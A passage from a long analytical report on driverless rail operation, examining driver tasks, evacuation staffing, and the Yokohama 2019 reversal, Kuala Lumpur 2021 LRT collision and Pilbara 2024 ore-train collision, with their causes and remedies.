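Part of that difficulty comes from work that drivers did but nobody had listed. Researchers in Helsinki looked for this work when the city planned to automate its metro fully by 2014. For *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work* (2010), they interviewed 12 people and observed four at work, then discussed the material in a workshop. *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011) reports three related studies that used the same method, in which researchers establish what a job must achieve before looking at how people do it.

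The researchers found that drivers anticipated events around the train, interpreted what they saw and reacted to it. Drivers also passed information between different parts of the metro. To give an invented example, a driver who notices an unusually crowded platform might warn the control room before any failure has set off an alarm. The researchers concluded that removing drivers without replacing these functions could make the service worse and raise safety issues.

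The samples were small, and the metro had chosen the participants. More importantly, Helsinki never tested the prediction. *Improving metro capacity and reliability*, by the metro's operator, Kaupunkiliikenne, now proposes semi-automated operation and says full automation would probably need more investment in the core tunnels and underground stations. The research shows that drivers did this work, but not how much worse a metro runs when they stop doing it.

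In a presentation published by ALAMYS (2012), an association of Latin American metros, RATP said that the new system on line 1 had to be "better than the train driver in all fields", which required a complete analysis of drivers' safety tasks. Such an analysis can only cover tasks that the analysts find. The Helsinki researchers found some tasks by watching drivers work, and a review of job descriptions would have missed them.

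Some replacements for the driver are simple. French driverless metros run a train without passengers along the line before service starts, and Fasquel reports that this train finds most of the obstacles. These include toolboxes and lanterns that night workers left on the track, and chairs and fire extinguishers that people threw there. Britain's 2024 principles do not require such a run every morning.

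On Dublin's planned MetroLink, customer service staff might check the tunnel and help passengers who fall ill. Transport Infrastructure Ireland's *The Benefits of Automation* (2020) describes an imaginary day on which staff ride the first trains out of the depot and look for anything unusual in the tunnel. Later that day, a passenger faints on a train. The control room uses the staff's tracked devices to find the nearest one and sends them to the platform before the train arrives. The train is delayed by four minutes. This is a designer's scenario in which the response goes well, so it isn't evidence of how quickly staff would arrive in worse conditions.

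### Unions and operators

The unions' strongest argument is that passengers on a train stopped in a tunnel need someone with them, and that a few people in a control room can't do the same job. ASLEF has more than 21,000 members, according to its response to ORR, so it also has jobs to protect, but its safety concern is reasonable.

French operators organised 161 evacuations between stations in 2024 on the metro and the RER, the Paris regional railway. Passengers let themselves out in another 22 cases. STRMTG also reports several mass evacuations between 2016 and 2023, some of which affected thousands of people. It warns that a control room may receive a very large number of alarms during a mass evacuation, and that the operator can only guess how many people need help and how long it will take. This will be harder on future lines, where stations will be further apart and trains will carry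 up to 2,000 people.

Operators can reply that a driver does not prevent evacuations. One of the mass evacuations was on RER A, which has drivers, and Fasquel found that lines with drivers had more organised evacuations in 2024 than lines without them. That is a fair answer to the claim that driverless trains strand more people, but not to the unions' point about what happens after the train has stopped. Testing that point would require comparing how long passengers waited, and how many let themselves out, with and without staff on board. Fasquel gives the number of spontaneous evacuations only for all lines together.

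UITP says that in cities with both automated and conventional lines, passengers are more satisfied with the automated ones, even after years of use, though it gives no survey figures. It attributes this partly to staff, who are easier to find when they are not shut in a cab. RATP (2024) also advertised having staff among the passengers as a benefit when it inaugurated the automated line 4.

The two sides also disagree about whether the new jobs are better. UITP says that staff on automated lines are happier and absent less often, but it bases this on its members' experience and publishes no figures. In Paris, some drivers were promoted, but Helsinki's drivers expected to be worse off. RMT London Calling, a website by activists in the RMT transport union, reported that the city planned to replace its 83 drivers with lower-paid guards and was resisting the union's demand to protect drivers'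 pay. Automation can lead to either outcome, depending on what the union and the employer negotiate.

Strikes can still disrupt automated lines. During the 2007 strikes in Paris, journalists said line 14 was running because it was automatic, which annoyed its director. The few people in its control room could have stopped the line, and Dunant credited good management for the fact that no strike had ever stopped it. More recently, according to clondoner92, wider RATP strikes have disrupted both line 1 and line 14.

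UITP's main safety evidence in September 2019 was that fully automated metros had gone more than 35 years without a death. That record is weak evidence about staffing, because lines with drivers can have good safety records too. Fasquel reports that no accident since 2006 has seriously injured a group of passengers on any French metro or on the RER lines it covers, with or without drivers. Driverless trains had also hurt people, including passengers in Yokohama three months before UITP published its claim, when a train set off in the wrong direction.

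## Yokohama 2019: a driverless train runs the wrong way

The train that set off in the wrong direction in Yokohama was on the Kanazawa Seaside Line, which is 10.8 kilometres long, has 14 stations and uses short rubber-tyred trains. The line carried about 52,790 passengers a day, according to the City of Yokohama's *金沢シーサイドラインの列車事故について* (2019). It opened with drivers in 1989 and has run trains with no staff on board since 1994.

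On 1 June 2019, a five-car train with 25 passengers left the Shin-Sugita terminus on schedule at 20:15, but it went backwards and hit the buffer at the end of the track at 25 km/h. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) lists 17 injured passengers, 12 of them seriously, which in Japan means they needed more than 30 days of treatment. Even in the car furthest from the buffer, three of the five passengers were hurt and two had broken bones.

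### A broken wire that did no harm for two trips

Two wires run the length of the train and signal the direction of travel to the units that control the motors. One is live when the train should go outbound, away from Shin-Sugita, and the other when it should go inbound.

In the first car, the outbound wire lay in a bundle of cables that rested on the edge of a steel plate. The wire was a lightweight type with only 0.4 mm of insulation, and the maker had left the edge of the plate square and rough. The bundle had probably touched the plate since the maker built the train in 2013. Over about 522,000 kilometres, vibration wore through the insulation until the wire shorted against the steel and melted.

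The workers who laid the cables could not see the plate behind them, and nobody inspected the wiring afterwards. The operator's monthly inspection, 11 days before the accident, recorded the wiring as good. When the Japan Transport Safety Board recreated the short circuit, about four times the rated current flowed through the circuit breaker, but for only 0.27 seconds, which was too brief to trip it. The breaker had a high rating because it also supplied the motor control units. A lower-rated breaker that protected only the direction wires would probably have tripped and applied the emergency brake, preventing the train from running.

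The train's event recorder logged the moment the wire went dead, on an outbound trip that had left Shin-Sugita at 19:15. The train began its return trip at 19:43, so the wire had been broken for between 32 minutes and an hour when the accident happened. The break raised no alarm, and the train kept running normally because its motor control units kept the last direction they had received when neither wire was live.

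| Trip | Direction ordered | Outbound wire | Inbound wire | Direction the motors drove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19:15 from Shin-Sugita, before the break | Outbound | Live | Dead | Outbound |
| Same trip, after the break | Outbound | Dead | Dead | Outbound, from memory |
| 19:43 from Kanazawa-Hakkei | Inbound | Dead | Live | Inbound |
| 20:15 from Shin-Sugita | Outbound | Dead | Dead | Inbound, from memory |

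The train turned round at Kanazawa-Hakkei without trouble because there it had to switch to the inbound wire, which still worked. It didn't need the outbound wire again until it turned round at Shin-Sugita, and by then the direction in memory was wrong.

### A confirmation from the wrong circuit

At 20:14:40, equipment at the station ordered the train to switch to outbound. A second later, the train sent back a signal that it had done so. The order and the reply matched, so at 20:14:55 the station equipment ordered the train to depart.

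The reply came from the circuit that selects the cab at the front of the train, not from the wires that controlled the motors. That circuit had switched correctly, and the train correctly showed headlights at the outbound end and tail lights at the end facing the buffer. The reply was limited in the same way as a light on a wall switch, which can show that someone has pressed the switch but not that the lamp has come on.

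The designers had planned to report the state of the direction wires, but changed their minds because of inching, in which a train that has overshot the platform backs up a little. The direction wires then switch over but the front cab stays the same, so the reply would not have matched the order from the station, causing an error. Reporting the selected cab, as the line's older trains did, avoided this error but also removed the comparison that would have revealed the broken wire.

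The day after the accident, The Japan Times (2019) reported the operator's accurate statement that data transmission had been normal and that the train had confirmed the change of direction. Britain's 2024 principles also require an unattended train to confirm that it is safe to move before it restarts, so a British operator would need to know exactly what that confirmation measures.

Two other protections did not work either. One was a reverse detector, which compared the rotation of the wheels with the signal on the direction wires. It worked only if one of those wires was live, so the break that sent the train backwards also disabled it.

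The station also had a protected zone for trains that ran past their stopping point. A train picked up the zone's signal through an antenna in its leading car. Because the train had officially switched to outbound, the active antenna was at the far end from the buffer, 24.586 metres from the start of the zone. The train hit the buffer after travelling only about 24.5 metres, with the antenna still 86 millimetres short of the zone and receiving a signal that allowed 40 km/h.

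### How long a person would have had to brake

The event recorder shows that the train started to move at 20:14:57 and reached 25 km/h about eight seconds later, at 20:15:05. A person would have had to brake well before then.

Suppose that the train accelerated steadily from rest to 25 km/h (6.94 m/s) over 24.5 metres. Its acceleration *a* would have been 6.94² ÷ (2 × 24.5), or about 0.98 m/s². Suppose also that its brakes slowed it by *b* = 1 m/s², and that they took effect *t* seconds after it started to move. The distance it covered before stopping would be

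½*at*² + (*at*)² ÷ 2*b*

The first part is the distance covered while speeding up, and the second is the distance covered while braking. Setting the total to 24.5 metres gives *t* ≈ 5.0 seconds.

| Brakes take effect after | Speed at that moment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 11 km/h | Stops about 16 m short of the buffer |
| 4 seconds | 14 km/h | Stops about 9 m short |
| 5 seconds | 18 km/h | Stops just short |
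| 6 seconds | 21 km/h | Hits the buffer at about 17 km/h |

Steady acceleration would have brought the train to the buffer in about seven seconds, a second less than the recorded time, so the real train probably gained speed more slowly at first. Using eight seconds to calculate the acceleration raises the estimated time for a person to act to about 5.5 seconds. Assuming stronger braking, at 1.5 m/s², has about the same effect. But the recorded brake pressure took a few tenths of a second to build up after the brake command, which shortens the time available. A person would have had roughly four and a half to five seconds to notice, decide and press the button.

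Braking slightly too late to avoid the buffer would still have helped. The buffer could absorb an impact at 10 km/h with the train's brakes on, and braking at about 5.4 seconds would have reduced the impact to that speed. Even with braking at six seconds, the train would have hit the buffer with less than half the energy it actually had.

### What the controllers saw

Three controllers were on duty. One monitored power and other facilities, and two watched all the trains and stations. They could stop any train remotely, but they had received no alarm before this one left and had no other sign that it needed stopping.

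The first sign of trouble on the controllers' displays was that the train had applied its emergency brake. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board, the crash itself had very probably triggered the brake by briefly knocking open a door in the third car.

A passenger then used the emergency intercom to say that the train had gone backwards and people seemed to be hurt. Station staff called to report many injuries. The controllers checked the platform camera, saw the train against the buffer and stopped all the other trains.

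The two controllers could have seen the train move off the wrong way if one of them had been watching the picture from Shin-Sugita. If each was looking at one of the 14 stations at random, the chance that at least one was looking at Shin-Sugita would have been about 14%, and that person would still have needed to react within five seconds. Controllers also watch train positions and other displays, so the real chance was probably lower.

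Shin-Sugita was one of only three stations on the line with staff. The staff there could not see the train, but they heard an unfamiliar noise and then a crash. At 20:17 the controllers asked them to arrange an ambulance, and at 20:18 the staff boarded the train and began checking the passengers.

The train had moved about three car lengths, so its doors no longer lined up with their usual platform gates. By chance, a door in the first car had stopped opposite the gate for the fourth car, and staff let the passengers out there. The ambulance crew arrived at 20:30, and the rescue of the injured ended at 20:56.

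The response was fast, partly because the train had stopped at a staffed station. But there were too few staff to take the details of everyone who was hurt. Police initially counted 14 injured passengers and the fire service 15. The operator has since printed contact cards for staff to give to injured passengers, so that passengers can get in touch later.

### How 63 meetings missed the hazard

The operator and the vehicle maker held 32 design review meetings between December 2008 and June 2010. The two companies and the device makers held another 31 meetings to coordinate the design. They studied what would happen if some control wires broke, but never considered a break in the direction wires. All the companies later told investigators that they had not imagined a train running backwards like this.

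The operator had never replaced its trains before, and the vehicle maker had never designed a train of this type. The operator had few staff and little design knowledge, so it expected the vehicle maker to take responsibility for the whole train, including the devices on board. The vehicle maker saw its job as fitting the devices together, and expected each device maker to answer for the safety of its own product. It also said it could not know everything the devices did, partly because their makers kept some details secret. As a result, nobody was clearly responsible for checking how the devices worked together.

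The vehicle maker also thought the motor control unit used its direction memory only for braking. The unit's maker used the memory for driving too, but assumed that other circuits would confirm the direction before sending a command to drive. The unit's specification did not describe what would happen if a command to drive arrived when both direction wires were dead.

The vehicle maker considered the reverse detector an important protection against any unintended reversal, but the detector's maker considered it a minor extra for trains that roll back slightly when starting uphill.

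Each arrangement had been safe on the trains it came from. On ordinary Japanese trains, the motor control unit generally receives a command to drive only if the direction is set. On the line's older trains, the two commands arrived separately, but the unit had no memory and would not start without a direction. The new trains combined separate commands with a unit that had a memory. Ishida and Yamamoto (2022), in *Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse*, trace the memory to a motor control system modelled on those of earlier trains with drivers. Ishida was a member of the Board that investigated the accident.

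A safety case can miss a hazard like this even if every supplier describes its own device accurately. The argument might have been that a train would not normally reverse without an order, and that the detector would stop it if it did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each protection fails once in 1,000 opportunities. Both would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent, but once in 1,000 if the failures came from a wire they shared. The vehicle maker's safety examination of the design ended with "no finding".

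The Japan Transport Safety Board recommended that Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, instruct railways and manufacturers on how to design or modify driverless systems. Before design begins, the companies should settle who is responsible for the whole system and compare what each regards as standard. They should also identify hazards systematically and check the finished design against them. The Board separately asked the ministry to consider making these steps a formal requirement.

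One method the Board suggested, failure mode and effects analysis, starts with a broken part and traces the consequences. For a break in the outbound wire, this would have taken only a few steps. With both wires dead, the motors run in the direction stored in memory. After an inbound trip, that direction is wrong, and the detector is off. But the analyst would have had to know that the memory also applied to driving, and the vehicle maker did not know this. The method therefore depends on the companies first exchanging the right information.

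In February 2022 the ministry sent the recommendation and an expert panel's report to industry bodies for reference, and notified railways through its regional offices, according to MLIT's *「無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道のシステム等の設計及び製造並びに改造時の安全性や信頼性に係る評価の適切な実施について」に関する対応について* (2022).

### Drivers return while engineers change the trains

The line reopened on 4 June, three days after the accident, with drivers at the controls. Japan Today reports that it ran about 60% of its usual trains and had them depart with slower acceleration. This would have given the drivers more time to react. On the assumptions above, halving the acceleration would have raised the time available for braking from five seconds to about eight.

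Six other Japanese operators of driverless trains also put people back on watch, posting observers on platforms where trains began their trips. By 14 June the operators had confirmed that their trains would not start if a direction wire broke, so they could withdraw the observers. Controllers watched these departures more closely until 19 July, while the operators checked for another possible cause, a faulty relay that swapped the two direction signals. These measures appear in MLIT's *「無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会」中間とりまとめ* (2019), the interim report of the ministry's expert panel.

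Engineers made four main changes to the Yokohama trains:

- The train now reports the state of the direction wires themselves, and cannot depart unless one of them is live.
- The motor control units drive the motors only when exactly one direction wire is live.
- The emergency brake comes on if the wheels turn while both wires are dead.
- Trains can no longer back up automatically after overshooting a platform.

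The last change removed the manoeuvre that had led the designers to report the wrong circuit, but someone must now move a train by hand if it overshoots. The operator also added protection to the cables and carried out a hazard analysis, which found no further safety problems. Ministry staff attended tests on the nights of 23 and 30 August before automatic running resumed. By then, drivers had been running the trains for nearly three months.

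### Would a driver have prevented the accident?

A driver in the front cab would probably have stopped the train. The driver would have seen the platform start to slide past in the wrong direction and had an emergency brake within reach. The Japan Transport Safety Board says that a crew on board would be expected to notice a reversal like this and stop the train.

Another accident in Yokohama three months later gives a rough idea of how quickly a driver might respond. A Keikyu express was approaching a level crossing blocked by a lorry. Jiji Press' *非常ブレーキ「1.8秒以内」 現場前の信号、反応「困難」* (2021) reports that the driver braked about four seconds after passing the point where the flashing warning signal became visible. Investigators thought poles beside the track might have made the driver notice it later. If a driver at Shin-Sugita had braked after the same delay, and the brakes had taken a little time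 to build up pressure, the train would have stopped five or six metres short of the buffer.

That is a narrow margin, and a driver who had spent years watching automatic departures might have taken a second or two longer to believe the train was going the wrong way. An attendant in the middle of the train would have needed to notice the movement and then reach a brake, and might only have softened the impact.

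The railway could have prevented this accident without a driver. MLIT's *無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会（第４回）* (2021) compares the trains of all seven operators. Only Yokohama's newer trains had the direction memory and would start with a broken direction wire. The line's older trains, which also ran without drivers, would have stayed in the station. That would have delayed passengers, and someone would have had to find the fault.

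### Would only a check on actual movement have worked?

The other trains in the same comparison would not have started at all, so a check on movement was not the only way to prevent the accident. A better choice of circuit breaker would probably have prevented it too.

Measuring the wheels' motion would still have been a very good backup. The existing reverse detector was set to act once a train moved backwards at 3 km/h or more for over a second. If it had worked, the train would have stopped within about three to five metres, on the same assumptions about acceleration and braking. The detector would have reacted much sooner than a person and could also have caught reversals with unforeseen causes.

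However, a movement sensor can detect wrong-way travel only if it has the correct direction for comparison. If a faulty relay had swapped the direction signals, the wheels would have turned the wrong way but still matched the live wire, so the detector would have missed the fault. To catch that fault, equipment has to compare the motors' direction with the original order from the station. The other six operators already made this kind of comparison before letting a train depart, and Yokohama's trains now do too.

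## Kuala Lumpur 2021 and the Pilbara 2024: collisions while recovering failed trains

The Yokohama train's equipment drove it the wrong way, but in Kuala Lumpur two years later, a person drove a train the wrong way after its automation had failed. It hit a train carrying 213 passengers. In Western Australia in 2024, a driverless ore train ran into wagons that a crew was trying to recover.

Recovering a failed train is a form of degraded operation. It is awkward on an automated line because staff move the failed train manually, relying on radio and written procedures, while the trains around it usually keep driving themselves. A train heading towards the failed one may have nobody at the front to see the danger.

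### Both computers fail on Train 40

The Kuala Lumpur collision happened on the Kelana Jaya line of the city's Light Rail Transit (LRT) system, which Prasarana Malaysia owns and Rapid Rail operates. *Communication breakdown led to LRT crash, probe concludes* (Mohsen, 2021) gives the fullest account. Train 40 had two on-board computers that communicated with the control centre, one of them a backup. The first failed at 18:26 on 24 May 2021. The passengers got off, and the train set out for the depot under automatic control, using the backup. At 20:13 the backup failed too, and the train stopped, as designed, in the tunnel between KLCC and Kampung Baru stations.

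The transport minister, Wee Ka Siong, called the double failure a coincidence. It may have been, but two failures on one train within two hours could also share a cause, such as a faulty power supply. The investigators found that Prasarana had maintained its trains properly, which does not rule out a shared cause.

The control centre called a hostler, the LRT's name for a person who drives a train by hand. The hostler had to reset both computers and drive south through Kampung Baru to a point near the next station, Dang Wangi, where the train could return to automatic mode. This required two handovers, from the automation to the hostler and back. The second handover never happened because Train 40 went north towards KLCC, where Train 81 was waiting with its passengers. The newspaper Malay Mail puts the collision at 20:33, twenty minutes after the backup failed.

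Reports differ on how many people were seriously injured. Free Malaysia Today's *Poor signal, delays pushed LRT driver to ignore SOPs* (2021) reports 47 serious injuries and minor injuries to everyone else aboard. Mohsen reports that 64 passengers went to hospital and counts only the six in intensive care as seriously hurt. All six had left intensive care by 10 June.

### The reservation that kept the track clear

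Controllers had made a manual route reservation that set aside the track the hostler needed and kept Train 81 at KLCC. MalaysiaNow's *Technical problems, communication failure behind LRT collision, says transport minister* describes the reservation as protection for Train 40 until it could run automatically again.

Wee said the control centre should have lifted the reservation only after making sure the hostler had finished the job and was moving in the right direction. The centre lifted it after Train 81 had waited about ten minutes, without accurate confirmation that Train 40 was back in automatic mode. Train 81 then left KLCC for Kampung Baru on the same track as Train 40, which was coming the other way.

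Free Malaysia Today's *Critical SOPs were ignored in LRT crash* (2021) reports that Train 81 "received inaccurate information" that Train 40 had departed. Because Train 81 was running automatically, the mistake must have been the control centre's. The published findings do not show whether the controllers thought Train 40 had already gone, thought it was back in automatic mode, or didn't check.

With both computers down, Train 40 had lost contact with the control centre, so the controllers relied on the hostler to tell them where it was. The hostler was supposed to read out track section numbers from time to time. Two successive numbers would show the train's direction as well as its position. If the sections were 100 metres long (an invented figure), a train at 20 km/h would cross one in 18 seconds, and two readings would have revealed the mistake in well under a minute.

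The hostler did not report any section numbers, which were the only check on the train's position, and the controllers did not ask for them. Wee accepted that conditions in the tunnel might have made the numbers hard to identify, and Prasarana also blamed poor radio signals. A railway can still make such a check safe if controllers keep the reservation in place when they hear nothing, but in Kuala Lumpur they lifted it.

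### From a negligent driver to a failure of procedure

The day after the crash, Wee, the minister, said preliminary investigations had found "negligence and carelessness of the train driver" (Malay Mail, 2021). The finding came from Malaysia's Land Public Transport Agency, according to *LRT collision a result of driver negligence, train driven in wrong direction* (Daily Express, 2021). The staff involved were already suspended, which was standard procedure during an investigation (Idris, 2021).

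Wee softened this a day later, saying the human factor was "merely a single facet" of an investigation that also covered technical and operational matters (The Star, *Dr Wee*, 2021).

A nine-member committee reported to the cabinet on 9 June. It found that both the hostler and the control centre had missed critical procedures. According to The Weekend Leader's *KL metro collision due to non-compliance with operating procedures*, it also found poor communication between them and weaknesses in the drivers' procedures. Wee now said that the hostler had acted unintentionally and that the committee had not set out to prove anyone's guilt.

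The committee's account is better because it explains why the trains collided. The first account left out the decision to release Train 81. Train 40 was in danger because it was driven the wrong way, but it would have met no other train on that stretch if Train 81 had stayed at KLCC.

Even so, the ministry and the operator described the staff's behaviour differently. Wee said the hostler and the controller had "overlooked" steps. Prasarana's chief executive, Norlia Noah, said they had followed the procedures at first and then ignored them under pressure from the delays and the bad radio link. A checklist helps people who forget steps, but people who skip them because the line is backing up need a better radio and managers who will accept the delay.

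Rosli, a transport expert quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Report on LRT crash not deep enough, says expert* (2021), asked why staff had not followed existing procedures and why the control centre had not noticed that two trains were on a collision course. Rosli also asked how anyone could be sure that staff would follow new procedures if they had not followed the old ones. The ministry's public summary does not answer these questions. The committee was also not fully independent of the government that oversees the railway, because the ministry's secretary-general, Isham Ishak, chaired it.

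The committee made 23 recommendations. Selangor Journal's *LRT train collision* (2021) reports that Prasarana and Rapid Rail had three months to carry out five, three to six months for another 11, and longer for the remaining seven. The ministry promised to audit progress periodically.

### How Rio Tinto runs its ore trains

Rio Tinto's AutoHaul railway carries iron ore from 16 mines to the coast of the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. The company finished introducing driverless trains there in December 2018, after Australia's rail safety regulator accredited the system. A typical train has 240 ore wagons, is 2.4 kilometres long and weighs about 28,000 tonnes when loaded.

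Staff in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, set each train's route. Computers on the train and in the operations centre then run it, including across 42 public level crossings, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*. Cameras on every locomotive send live pictures to Perth, according to the Western Australian Government's *McGowan Government congratulates Rio Tinto on AutoHaul*. When a train breaks down, drivers based along the railway have to travel to it.

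The railway had several accidents before May 2024. In September 2022, 20 wagons at the rear of a driverless train derailed. OHS Career's *Rio reviewing driverless derailment* lists two more derailments, one near Karratha in June 2023 and one near Dampier in February 2024, when the train was empty. These accidents do not show that automation made the railway more dangerous. Ore trains with drivers also derail, and a fair comparison would need the causes of the derailments and the distance each kind of train had run.

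### What hit the wagons

The Mining and Energy Union's *'A catastrophic failure of safety systems'* (2024) is the most detailed public account of the 2024 collision, and gives the workers' version. At 20:05 on 12 May, a loaded driverless train broke in two behind its 18th wagon after applying too much power going over a crest. Drivers took the front part away and left 222 wagons on the line.

Four hours later, six workers were at the northern end of those wagons, starting to couple them to relief locomotives. At about 00:10 a mayday radio call warned of a potential collision, and the two workers on board got off. At about 00:23 a second loaded driverless train ran into the southern end. The collision damaged three locomotives and 22 wagons, according to OHS Career.

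Unlike the union, the regulator first said that the recovery train "is reported to have collided" with the train it was sent to recover. It told Reuters this on the day of the accident, in a report carried by Mining Weekly as *Rio Tinto says a driverless iron-ore train derailed in Western Australia*. The union's version is more likely to be right on this point, because Rio Tinto said that one of its loaded driverless trains had hit stationary wagons, and the relief locomotives had a driver and no ore. The regulator was also passing on an early report, not a finding.

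Rio Tinto and the Mining and Energy Union also disagreed about how close the workers were. The company said that nobody was in the vicinity. The union called this untrue in its first statement, *Workers lucky to be alive after automated Rio Tinto iron ore train* (2024), which counted five workers, and it later raised the count to six. At roughly ten metres a wagon, the workers would have been about 2.2 kilometres from the impact, so Rio Tinto's description is defensible if it meant the vicinity of the collision point. But the workers were beside, or had just left, the line of wagons that was about to be hit by a train weighing thousands of tonnes. The union pointed out that a train can break anywhere along its length, so the next crew might be working at the other end.

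### The override and the missing thirteen minutes

The union believes the collision began with a command called the "On-Site" override, which a controller uses to authorise relief locomotives to approach a disabled train. The override presumably lets them onto track that the signalling would otherwise keep closed. The union says Rio Tinto had recently introduced it, after a collision at Marandoo, to make these movements safer.

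The procedure relies on the approaching train having a driver, who talks to the person in charge of the coupling and stops short of the protected area. The union says the controller mistakenly sent the override to the loaded train south of the wagons, and that this train had nobody on board to notice. A supervisor was supposed to check and approve the command before the controller sent it.

The union adds that a driver who receives the override has 30 seconds to respond before the brakes come on automatically. Under the same rule, a driverless train would have stopped because nobody was there to respond. The union does not explain why this didn't happen. Perhaps the designers switched off the prompt on trains without drivers because it would have stopped them needlessly in normal running.

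The union's times also raise the question of why the approaching train did not stop before the collision, which deserves an official answer. If the mayday went out at 00:10 and the collision happened at 00:23, there were thirteen minutes in which to stop it. A train travelling at 60 km/h would have stopped in less than three minutes and within 1.4 kilometres, even if it could brake at only 0.1 m/s². Both of the union's times are approximate, so the real gap may have been much shorter. If it wasn't, then either nobody in Perth told the train to stop or the command did not work.

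According to Mining Monthly, Rio Tinto rejected the union's claims and said its reviews since the collision had left it confident in the signalling, AutoHaul and its operating procedures. But Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024), citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that the company suspended the override during the investigation. The union took this as tacit confirmation of its account. The suspension makes it likely that the override had some part in the events, but it doesn't confirm the union's account, since a careful company would suspend a suspect procedure before knowing whether it was to blame.

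### An investigation without a public result

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) decided not to investigate, but the Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) was still investigating on 5 July 2024, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*. ONRSR does not appear to have published any results since then.

The *Rail Safety Report 2023–2024* from the regulator, ONRSR, records five collisions on running lines in the year to June 2024. None involved a passenger train or caused a serious injury. The Pilbara collision is presumably one of the five, but the report groups the causes into broad categories and does not match them to operators.

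It is a pity that the ATSB did not investigate, because ONRSR's investigations look mainly at whether an operator complied with the law. ONRSR must publish its reasons if it accepts an undertaking from a company, according to its *Enforceable Voluntary Undertakings*. An investigation that ends without an undertaking or a prosecution may leave other railways with much less to learn from. After Yokohama, by contrast, the investigators published enough detail for another operator to check its own wiring.

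### Mistakes about a train's mode

A mode error occurs when someone does the right thing for a mode that the machine is not in. In Kuala Lumpur, the controllers released Train 81 as if Train 40 had left or was running automatically again, but the hostler was still driving Train 40. In the Pilbara, according to the union, a command meant for a train with a driver went to a driverless one. Outside railways, a mistake about the state of a console contributed to the loss of an unmanned aircraft at Nogales, Arizona, in 2006.

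| | Kuala Lumpur | Pilbara, on the union's account |
|---|---|---|
| What had failed | Both computers on an empty train | A coupling, leaving 222 wagons on the line |
| Protection removed | Route reservation, lifted too early | Closed track around the wagons, presumably opened by the override |
| What the controller seems to have assumed | Train 40 was out of the way or back in automatic mode | The override was going to locomotives with a driver |
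| What was true | A hostler was driving Train 40 towards KLCC | It went to a loaded train with nobody on board |
| A check that would have stopped it | Proof of Train 40's position before the release | Equipment that rejects the override on a driverless train |

The Pilbara controller might have known that the loaded train was driverless and selected it by mistake. A clearer display of each train's mode would not help much with that error. Equipment that blocks the override from being sent to a driverless train would work whether the controller had misunderstood the mode or picked the wrong train.

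In Kuala Lumpur, equipment could have kept the reservation in place until Train 40's computers were communicating again. This would have blocked the release, because the computers never reconnected. But some trains cannot be restarted, and staff need a way to reopen the line after towing one away. The railway could then ask for evidence from someone who isn't under pressure to get trains moving, such as a member of staff at Dang Wangi who has seen the train arrive.

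Requiring a second person's approval offers less protection than it seems to. The Pilbara supervisor apparently approved the override, perhaps after looking at the same screen as the controller. Approval would protect better if the supervisor had to check independently which train was meant, for example by asking the driver of the relief locomotives to read back the train's number.

Controllers on railways with drivers face the same difficulty. ATSB's *Ore train collision near Cloncurry final report* found that a controller in Queensland had few ways to verify independently that a section was clear before letting a second train into it. The railway then relied more on the second train's crew to see an obstruction in time, a safeguard that driverless trains lack.

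### Losing practice at recovery

Isham said that a failure of the on-board computers "seldom happens", and that everyone therefore needs a procedure they understand. If a metro had 60 hostlers and 12 failures a year that required one of them to drive a train out of a tunnel, each hostler would do it about once every five years. The controllers, who have to decide when to release the other trains, would also be out of practice.

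Bainbridge's argument about fading skills only partly fits the Kuala Lumpur collision. The hostler does not seem to have had trouble handling the controls. The failures were in knowing which way the train was facing, reporting its position and waiting for confirmation. People who are in practice can also make these mistakes, particularly in the dark with a queue of trains behind them. The ministry did not say when the hostler or the controller had last done a recovery, so lack of practice is a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

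The Pilbara may be different. The union says that trains regularly break apart at the crest where this one did, so the local drivers had probably recovered trains there before, though the override was new. The union's concern about skills is about driving. It says that AutoHaul has made it harder for drivers to keep up their required competencies and has limited what controllers can see.

An unfamiliar procedure can be dangerous even for drivers who work every day. ONRSR's *Annual Report 2023–2024* (2025) describes how a passenger train derailed at Wallan, in Victoria, in February 2020, killing two rail workers. A fire had damaged the signalling, and the resulting speed restrictions caused congestion. The track operator improvised a new way of working to relieve the congestion, without a formal risk assessment. Nobody had made sure the driver knew about the latest changes, and the train took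 a turnout too fast. As in Kuala Lumpur, staff were under pressure to clear delays while the normal protection was out of use.

### New barriers in Kuala Lumpur and the Pilbara

Prasarana began tightening its procedures on 30 May 2021, before the committee had reported. Free Malaysia Today lists the main measures:

- two hostlers on every hand-driven train in the underground section between Pasar Seni and Damai
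- a mandatory check by the hostler and the control centre that the train is facing the right way
- a buffer zone that keeps other trains further from a failed one
- a speed limit of 20 km/h for hand-driven trains
- short emergency exercises every Sunday evening, and more training for hostlers

The direction check most directly addresses what happened. It would work best if it continued after the train started moving, since two people can agree on a direction and both be wrong. A second hostler can watch for section numbers and work the radio while the first one drives, but both are in the same dark tunnel with the same poor signal.

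The buffer zone gives people time to react. At 20 km/h, a train going the wrong way would take 90 seconds to cross a 500-metre buffer (again an invented length). But Prasarana describes the buffer as part of the manual route reservation. If lifting the reservation also removes the buffer, the buffer would not have kept Train 81 away.

The speed limit helps a hostler stop for something that is standing still, but it protects much less against an automatic train coming the other way. If such a train were doing 40 km/h and the hostler stopped before the impact, the trains would still collide at 40 km/h instead of 60, with less than half the energy. The speed limits in Britain's 2024 principles have the same weakness.

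The Sunday exercises could give hostlers much more practice. If two of the 60 hostlers in the example above took part each week, each would get a turn about every seven months, compared with one real failure every five years. This would help with recovery only if the exercises included it and controllers took part using the actual radios. Prasarana has not published what the exercises cover. Remote driving, which several European railways are testing, might eventually spare staff the trip into the tunnel, but someone would still have to keep other trains away.

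All these measures except the buffer zone depend mainly on people following a procedure, which is what failed in May 2021. None of the measures Prasarana announced at the time would clearly have prevented a controller from lifting a reservation too early.

Rio Tinto's only known change has been to suspend the override, which removes the risk of sending it to the wrong train. But if the union is right that the company created the override to prevent collisions during recovery, crews now need some other protection when they bring locomotives up to a disabled train. Rio Tinto has not said publicly what that protection is.

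## Japan's Kashii Line: a person at the front who watches but does not drive

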